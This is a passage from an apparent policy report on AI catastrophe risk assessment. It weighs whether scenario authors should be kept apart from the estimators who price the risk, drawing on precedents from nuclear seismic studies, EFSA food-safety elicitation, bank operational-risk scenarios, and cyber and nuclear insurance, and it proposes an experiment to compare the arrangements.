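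Integrators are also told not to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to include everyone's views. Even a small weight can change the estimate a lot. If the team in the example gave 5% to a third model, under which the yearly chance was 1 in 50, the estimate would rise from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 740. An AI panel could make the same mistake by including an extreme scenario out of politeness to its author.

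Another rule restricts what the team knows about its own results. A utility may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking. If the team learned that its interim estimate was slightly above that level, it might be tempted to lower it. The NRC therefore suggests that early calculations show shaking only relative to a base case. The team can then see that one assumption raises the result by 40%, but not whether the estimate exceeds what the design can withstand. An AI exercise could similarly tell estimators that the length of an outage changes the expected loss threefold, without telling them how close the total is to a regulator's limit.

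### Has the earthquake procedure worked?

The NRC acknowledges that "there is no quantitative test" of whether the final distribution properly represents the defensible views. A plant's operating history is also unlikely to test the estimates. If they are right, shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.6% chance of occurring during 60 years of operation. In their closing letter, the reviewers can therefore certify the procedure and the reasoning, but not that the estimates are correct.

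The procedure has spread widely. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC asked the owners of all operating US nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazard. By 2018 every plant had a study at the third of the procedure's four levels, which rise in cost and complexity. Teams have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and for dams as well as nuclear plants. NRC staff took part in a smaller, second-level study published in 2021.

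The NRC expects the larger studies to remain valid for longer because their teams search more thoroughly for data and rival models. A National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's 1997 report said the report's most important message was that choosing experts carefully and facilitating their discussions skilfully improves a study. Stable results would be an improvement on the 1980s, but they could still be inaccurate.

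The two highest levels differ in how they combine judgements. At level 3, one team argues until it agrees on a single logic tree. At level 4, experts or small teams each build their own tree and a facilitator combines them, often with equal weights. The NRC has equal confidence in both, but level 3 has become the more popular choice for nuclear plants, partly because it is less burdensome.

Either level would be too expensive for dozens of AI scenarios a year. The project manager alone has to spend at least half their time on such a study. A level 1 study needs only about two people to evaluate and integrate the evidence and about two to review the work, and it involves little or no contact with outside experts. The reviewers still have to follow the work from the start, because a problem found at the end might mean repeating almost the whole study.

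### The Red Book: separate questions, shared institutions

The company that pays for an earthquake study may watch the workshops but may not intervene in the estimates. US agencies that regulate chemicals faced a similar problem earlier, when critics suspected officials of adjusting the science to suit the decisions they wanted. One proposed remedy was to move the scientific work to a separate body.

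In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book, a committee of the US National Research Council urged agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. Assessors estimate how many cancers a chemical causes, and managers decide whether to ban it, given the cost of doing so. But the committee advised against giving the two jobs to separate institutions.

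One reason was that assessors who were cut off from the regulators might produce work that was late or didn't help with the decision. Separation also wouldn't remove policy from the science. If a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, the data may not show what it does to people at low doses, so the assessor has to make an assumption. Choosing a cautious one is partly a policy decision, even if the assessor works in a separate organisation. The committee preferred guidelines that settled such assumptions in advance, together with a written assessment that the public could read before the agency made its decision.

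Later National Research Council reports called for more exchange between the two sides. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that people affected by a decision help define the problem and discuss the analysis as it proceeds. *Science and Decisions* (2009) added a planning stage before the assessment, in which officials, assessors and others discuss the options. It kept the 1983 distinction, and officials were still not supposed to influence the results.

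For AI, the planning stage could prevent a panel from spending months studying the risk of releasing a model without safeguards when the developer is choosing between two sets of safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the same company estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If the code adopted the Red Book's distinction, the company could keep both jobs but would have to write down its estimate, and the assumptions behind it, before deciding whether to release the model.

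### Food safety: who asks and who answers

The European Union chose the separate institution that the Red Book had advised against. It created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after what Lund University describes as crises of confidence in food safety. EFSA assesses risks and answers questions from decision-makers in Brussels and the member states, who then decide what to do.

EFSA also divides the work within an expert elicitation. Its 2014 *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* assigns each phase to a group. The working group of scientists already assessing the risk defines the problem. A steering group turns the problem into a precise question, selects the experts and chooses a method, which can be SHELF, Delphi or Cooke's model. An elicitation group then questions the experts, and the working group receives the documented result.

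If EFSA's procedure were used for AI, the working group might want to know how much worse AI will make attacks on cloud providers. Experts can't put a single number on that, so the steering group could instead ask how many outages of more than five days AI-aided attacks will cause at the three largest providers between 2027 and 2031. Because the working group doesn't run the elicitation, it has less opportunity to pick experts or wording that favour the answer it expects. But the question may change in the handover. The working group might also care about two-day outages, and discover only at the end that nobody had asked about them.

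EFSA doesn't always require the full division of roles. Its guidance on planning assessments also allows informal and "semi-formal" expert judgement. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describe 12 courses that taught EFSA's staff and experts a semi-formal method alongside the three standard ones. They note that an existing working group may use any of these methods itself, so the scientists who framed a question may also answer it. This is quicker, and the scientists know exactly what the question means, but nobody outside the group has checked the wording.

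### Banks: staff with a reason to guess low

In banking, as in AI development, the people who know most about a danger may benefit from understating it. In 2004 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, agreed rules that let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk. This is the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The capital had to be enough to cover a year's losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

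Records alone couldn't support such an estimate. A December 2010 draft of the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* guidelines reports that a survey of about 40 banks found fewer than 40 losses above €100 million. The banks therefore had to combine their own records with other banks' losses, indicators of how well their controls worked, and scenarios. In the median bank, scenarios directly contributed 55% of the capital requirement. The figure was 84% in Japan, where banks had recorded few large losses, and 33% in North America, where they had recorded many more.

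Banks usually developed the scenarios in workshops, where business managers and risk specialists described a plausible severe loss, such as a trader hiding losing trades, and estimated its frequency and size. The managers knew where the controls were weak, but they also had a motive to give low figures. If a business unit persuades the workshop that its 1-in-1,000-year loss is €300 million when it is really €500 million, the bank holds €200 million less capital. If each euro of capital costs 10 cents a year, the bank saves €20 million a year. There is about a 1% chance that a €500 million loss will expose the error within ten years.

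Supervisors knew about this problem. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011) required the staff overseeing the process to be independent of the business units, and called for a "robust independent challenge process". It warned of motivational bias, overconfidence, anchoring and estimates that depend on how a list divides up the possibilities. An EU rule, reproduced in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 26 Scenario analysis*, has supervisors check for misrepresentation by assessors whose interests conflict with the purpose of the exercise.

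*Biases in scenario analyses and how to mitigate them* describes a workshop where more than ten senior managers assessed a single scenario. The organisers wanted many views, partly to counter "political intentions". They estimated that an hour of ten such managers' time costs €30,000 to €50,000.

### How independent was the challenge?

The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) surveyed 42 banks that used or planned to use their own models. A risk-control team reviewed the scenarios at 93% of the banks, and auditors did so at 83%. But the risk-control team often also ran the process that produced the scenarios, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The Committee wanted further checks by people who had not been involved.

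Risk staff could also influence the result after the workshop, by choosing the curve that turned the answers into a capital figure. Suppose a workshop says that half of all losses of a certain kind will exceed €10 million and 5% will exceed €100 million. The bank needs the loss that only one event in 1,000 will exceed:

| Curve that fits both answers | Loss that one event in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|
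| Lognormal throughout | €756 million |
| Lognormal, with a Pareto tail (index 1.1) for the top 5% | €3.5 billion |

The workshop's answers are the same in both rows, so anyone who challenged only those answers would miss a nearly fivefold difference. The Basel Committee found that banks very often chose the type of curve beforehand, usually a lognormal, and used the scenarios only to fit it. It told banks to consider several curves for different kinds of risk.

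US regulators doubted that banks could credibly mix imagined losses with real ones in a single model. One alternative they accepted was to model the scenarios separately and use the result to check the estimate from real losses. If a bank's recorded losses implied that it needed €400 million of capital, with a plausible range of €300 million to €550 million, a scenario result of €500 million would probably not change the estimate. A result of €900 million would be a reason to raise it.

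### What happened when the capital rules changed

In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to replace banks' own operational-risk models with a standard formula. The formula uses a bank's income and, where national supervisors choose, its past losses, but no scenarios. The committee said that some banks had held too little capital to cover their operational losses, and that losses from causes such as misconduct had shown how hard this risk was to model. Some of the banks with too little capital had used simpler methods, so the shortfalls weren't a clean test of scenario analysis. But supervisors decided to stop relying on the models even after years of independent challenge.

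The United States has been slower to change. A March 2026 proposal would simplify the capital rules for large banks (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*). According to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*, it would also end the use of internal models for operational risk. It was still a proposal in June (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Banks continue to write scenarios for their own planning. ORX's *2024 Scenario Maturity Matrix* (2024) helps financial institutions rate their scenario work on a three-point scale. According to the blog RiskTemplate (2026), where banks must assess their own capital needs, examiners review the scenarios and look for evidence of debate, not only consensus. For stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe shock, the BIS tells banks to specify who develops and approves the scenarios and who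 challenges the results. Under the new Basel rules, scenarios no longer feed directly into a capital formula, which should weaken banks' motive to understate them. An AI regulator could likewise use developers' scenarios to find weaknesses but base fees or capital requirements on something developers can't influence as easily.

### Where each field draws the line

| Field | Main boundary | Who describes the event | Who estimates its probability | Who estimates the damage |
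|---|---|---|---|---|
| US earthquake studies | Between arguing for a model and weighing all the models | Proponents and the evaluation team | The evaluation team | Engineers, in later work |
| US chemical regulation, under the Red Book | Between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it | Assessors | Assessors | Assessors |
| EFSA's formal elicitations | Between framing a question, running the elicitation and answering | Working group and steering group | Experts | Experts, if the question asks for it |
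| Banks' operational risk | Between making an estimate and challenging it | Business and risk staff | The same staff | The same staff |

None of these divisions exactly matches the one between scenario author and estimator. In earthquake studies, evaluators can question a model's proponent in person and build a new model if they dislike the existing ones, but underwriters who receive a finished AI scenario can do neither. Banks let the same people write the scenarios and make the estimates, and relied on others to object.

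EFSA's formal procedure comes closest to this division of roles, because the people who write the question don't answer it. But its steering group tries to write a neutral question, while Carpenter and colleagues want a detailed story. EFSA's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether a separate group of estimators can avoid being swayed by a vivid narrative.

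## Should scenario authors be kept apart from those who price the risk?

Other fields offer little direct evidence, so the case for separating the roles in AI rests mostly on argument. Authors may defend a scenario because they wrote it, and they may gain from alarming or reassuring people. They also probably get the job for their imagination, which doesn't indicate how well they judge probabilities.

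### What separation would cure

An author who has spent three months on a scenario will probably want people to take it seriously. Carpenter and colleagues assume, without testing it, that outside underwriters would be more sceptical. The evidence about authors is mixed. In Koehler's study, authors were often less confident than readers, and Carlsmith differed from the superforecasters in other ways besides having written the report. Separation would keep the author's pride out of the estimate, but the underwriters would still read the same vivid text. An author's attachment to a scenario is therefore a fairly weak reason on its own to separate the roles.

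A financial or political stake is a better reason to separate the two roles. Suppose a developer's model has a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. If the filter fails 5% of the time but the developer says 1%, the estimated loss will be a fifth of its true value. A campaign group might instead overstate the failure rate. An outside estimator has no reason to make either error, unless their income depends on the scenario's author.

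That kind of dependence is common. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises proposals to let AI developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

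Weil prefers insurers because they pay when they are wrong. In 1894, fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. But a developer could buy cover from a captive, an insurer it owns, which would have little reason to contradict it. Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes and bar captives from providing the cover.

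An insurer can't lose more than it has, so Weil accepts that it has no more at stake than a paid auditor in the most extreme catastrophes. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. That might catch an insurer that hid a test result, but it would be much harder to catch one that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 when the evidence supported 1 in 1,000.

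Insurers may also have reasons to give high figures. From conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5%. If the AI premium covered only expected losses, insurers would have to expect to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Much of the premium is probably a charge for uncertainty, so an agency should ask underwriters what probability they believe rather than what premium they would charge.

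The two jobs also require different skills. Trout reviews how insurers have dealt with past catastrophes and concludes that they price the dangers they recognise fairly well but miss those they haven't imagined. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and coped reasonably well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered cyberattacks or interrupted business took unexpected losses, because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns or a sudden move to remote work. A scenario written by somebody else might have helped them. This seems the best argument for dividing the work, but it only requires different people for the two jobs, and they could still talk to each other.

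### What gets lost in the handover

Suppose an author writes in scenario A that the provider "needs six days to restore service", imagining a steady recovery in which the average customer is offline for three days. An underwriter who assumes that every customer waits the full six days will double the estimated loss, from $50 billion to $100 billion if each day costs the same. Asking the author how quickly customers regain service would prevent this mistake.

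Some gaps in underwriters' information are harder to fill. Scenario authors remember the alternatives they rejected, and they may know from confidential tests that AI agents usually fail at a particular step of the attack. Underwriters who see only the finished scenario have to guess at such things, perhaps without realising it.

People also withhold information deliberately. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how cyber insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. The lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the victim's opponents could use it in court. The insurers' claims data may then not show which safeguards work. AI developers facing lawsuits would have the same reason to tell underwriters very little.

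### The experts work for the developers

Trout acknowledges that nearly all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry. An outside panel therefore knows too little, but a developer's own staff may have reasons to understate the risk.

Trout favours a mutual, a jointly owned insurer, which could borrow the developers' engineers. The nuclear industry has similar programmes. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) add that the mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

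Suppose five developers own the mutual equally, and one persuades it to undercharge them by $10 million a year. That developer bears a fifth of the shortfall, so it gains $8 million. The other four lose $2 million each, and they employ people who can spot the error. The arrangement is weaker against an error that benefits all five, such as one that convinces regulators AI in general is safer than it is. The borrowed engineers would also know they were going back to their employers.

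Weil suggests that ordinary insurers could hire the same specialists as an auditor. They would charge more for systems that are hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to share what they know. But many insurers are leaving the market. Allen cites a report from April 2026 that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. An insurer that excludes AI has little reason to employ anybody who understands it. Those that stay will need better tools, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists eight components the industry has to develop, including incident data and catastrophe models.

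### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether outside estimators with money at stake can judge a new and changing technology. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the market, because it hoped insurers would learn which defences worked and reward firms for using them.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this didn't happen. Most insurers set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry and learn about its security from a questionnaire. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Closer inspection needs specialists whom most insurers don't employ, and clients and brokers press for light checks. A surge in ransomware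 claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Trout replies that insurers have estimated their total losses well. The usual measure is the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums, and insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them $3 billion and WannaCry $60 million, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4%. Trout blames the high losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which gave criminals new opportunities.

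The pandemic may have worsened the surge but can't explain it, because the surge began in 2019. The figure for 2017 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by Trout's own yardstick a ratio below 40% suggests that insurers were charging too much. They may have survived NotPetya through caution rather than accurate estimates. Trout also notes that cyber policies exclude or limit many catastrophic losses, and insurers can raise their premiums after a bad year. An AI panel asked about a $2 trillion loss would have none of these protections.

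The two sides agree that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent. Their disagreement matters most for judging an individual firm. Estimating the chance that one developer's safeguards will fail requires detailed knowledge of that developer, whereas estimating what a cloud outage would cost the whole country may not require knowing how well each customer has set up its logins. Insurers can still make cover conditional on precautions, and Tech Policy Press credits their worries about cyber risk with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This is evidence that insurers can change behaviour, but it is little evidence of how accurate their estimates are.

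Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging precedent. Trout describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. The study arrived at about once in 400 reactor-years, compared with once in 20,000 in a report commissioned by the US government. For 100 reactors, that means an accident every four years rather than every 200. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

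Premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may not have believed the figure of 1 in 400. Still, they were outsiders with money at stake, and they did better than the official study. But they had also inspected the plants, which underwriters who receive only a text can't do.

### Who decides what gets priced?

Even perfect estimators can't correct a biased choice of scenarios. Suppose a developer writes nine scenarios that its safeguards handle well, each with an expected annual loss of $10 million, and leaves out one with an expected annual loss of $1 billion. Independent estimators who price all nine correctly would report a total of $90 million, although the true total is $1.09 billion.

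Keeping scenario authors apart from estimators protects better against exaggeration than against omission. Estimators can give a far-fetched scenario a very low frequency, but they can't give any frequency to a scenario they never receive. An agency that mainly fears complacency should therefore worry more about who writes the list of scenarios than about who estimates the probabilities. It could publish the titles of the scenarios it rejected, or let estimators add their own, as Lloyd's does.

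New authors may help too. Carpenter and colleagues note that repeated work on the same kind of catastrophe may become more efficient but lose the benefit of people who approach the problem differently.

### Separate people, same mistakes

Authors and estimators who never meet can still rely on the same papers, test results and software, as the example of CyberCube at Lloyd's showed. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) say that Moody's is developing a commercial tool that sorts losses into the categories used in the Treasury's terrorism exercise. If dozens of insurers bought it, the same problem could arise. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that language models could help write scenarios. If underwriters used the same model to assess those scenarios, they could overlook the same things as the scenario authors.

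Suppose an estimator's error has two independent parts, one personal and one shared by the whole panel. Each part alone typically makes the estimate about 3.2 times too high or too low. The table shows the typical error after the agency combines the estimates with a geometric mean.

| Estimators | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One person | 5.1 times too high or too low |
| Ten people on one panel | 3.3 times |
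| A thousand people on one panel | 3.2 times |
| Two panels of five, with different shared errors | 2.4 times |
| Ten people with no shared error | 1.7 times |

Physically separating a scenario's author from the estimators does not correct errors they have in common. Enlarging a panel from ten people to 1,000 barely helps either, because the new members make the same mistake. Splitting the original ten into two panels that use different sources helps much more. For AI, one panel might consist of insurers using a commercial catastrophe model and the other of security researchers who work from recorded attacks.

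### Arrangements between full separation and one team

An agency could keep the scenario's author separate from the underwriters but let the underwriters send written questions through a neutral facilitator, who would give everyone on the panel the same answers. The facilitator would pass on a question about whether service returns gradually, but would remove any argument from the author for a particular probability.

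Another option is to use several author teams and several panels. Three teams could each write about a week-long failure of a cloud region, and three panels would each read one version and estimate how often such failures occur. For each of the next two scenarios, the agency would pair every team with a new panel. If the panel reading one particular team's version estimated twice the frequency that the other panels did in all three scenarios, the writing would probably be influencing the estimates.

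The author could also give an estimate privately after the panel has finished. Suppose the panel says 1 in 1,000 and the author says 1 in 100. The agency would publish both figures and ask the author to explain the gap. The explanation might be a fact that the panel should have had, or only a strong feeling about the story.

A standing integrator would go further. This small permanent team would question both authors and estimators and set the final figure, much as the evaluation team does in an earthquake study. It could learn, for example, that one panel always overestimates how long outages last.

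| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main cost | If the scenario is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions through a facilitator | Corrects misreadings | Takes longer, and the facilitator may remove something useful | Facilitator and panel need clearance |
| Several teams and panels | Reveals the influence of a particular author or panel | Roughly triples the work, with three of each | Hardest to keep secret, because many more people are involved |
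| Author estimates last | Keeps the author's knowledge without influencing the panel | Author may exaggerate to influence the public | Nobody new needs to see it |
| Standing integrator | Keeps lessons from one scenario to the next | The team's own biases affect every result | The same cleared team can handle every secret scenario |

For a first trial, written questions combined with a late estimate from the author look like good value, since neither needs many extra people.

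A secret scenario may justify dividing the work differently. In the subway attack that Carpenter and colleagues describe, insurers need to know how many people the nerve agent reached, but not how the terrorist made it. A small panel with security clearance could estimate the chance of the attack, while ordinary insurers estimated the loss from a version that left out the chemistry. Both groups would need the same definition of the event, such as a nerve-agent attack that exposes about 5,000 people.

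### An experiment to compare the arrangements

The experiment suggested earlier would measure how writing or reading a story changes people's estimates. A different one could test who should estimate the probability once the story exists. The organiser would collect scenarios about ordinary events that will either happen or not within a year or two, such as a long cloud outage or a ransomware attack that closes a hospital for a week. Three groups would then estimate the probabilities:

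- the authors
- outsiders who see only the text
- outsiders who may also question the author

The scenario authors would give their estimates before anyone questioned them, in case the questions changed their minds. Everyone would estimate the chance of a defined class of events, such as any outage of more than 24 hours at three named providers, so that the score wouldn't depend on the exact scenario happening.

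The simplest design would assign each scenario at random to one of the groups, but it would need thousands of scenarios. Suppose each event has a 10% chance of happening, and one group always says 10% while the other always says 20%. The second group's Brier score would be worse by only 0.01 on average, a small difference compared with the effect of chance variation in which events happen. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the organiser would need about 7,000 scenarios per group.

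It is much more efficient for all three groups to estimate the same scenarios. The organiser would randomly choose which outsiders worked on each scenario and which of them could ask questions. If an event doesn't happen, the group that said 20% does worse by 0.03, and if it happens, that group does better by 0.17. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, so the number of scenarios needed is:

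(2.8 × 0.06 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 280

The 2.8 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The organiser would need more scenarios if the events were related, since one bad year for cloud providers could determine the outcomes of many scenarios at once.

If the authors did worst, an agency would have good reason to keep them away from the estimates. If the outsiders who saw only the text did worst, the agency should let estimators ask questions. The organiser could also recruit some authors from AI developers and campaign groups, to see whether people with a stake in the answer make larger errors. Adding a group that saw only a one-line question would show whether the scenarios helped at all.

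The organiser should score estimates of size as well as probability. The length of an outage or the number of customers affected would be a better measure than the insured loss, which can remain uncertain long afterwards.

The results would carry over to catastrophes only in part. If each of the 280 events had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be 76%. If none did, a group that said 1 in 1,000 and a group that said 1 in 10,000 would look about equally good. The organiser could compare events with chances of roughly 30%, 10% and 3% to see whether the differences between the groups grow as the events become rarer, but extending that pattern to 1 in 1,000 would still be a guess.

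Ordinary events are also easier for outsiders to estimate, because they can look up how often cloud providers have failed. Catastrophes have no such record, so outsiders would depend more on the scenario's text, and misreadings and vivid writing would probably affect their estimates more. Authors would also have less at stake with ordinary events, since few people's careers depend on predicting a two-day outage. The experiment could therefore underestimate the problems with both arrangements.

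Misreadings are the easiest part to study directly. The organiser could ask outsiders how long they thought the outage lasted or whether the backups survived, and compare their answers with what the author meant. This would work equally well for scenarios A and B, because the organiser can check a reader's understanding without waiting for a catastrophe.
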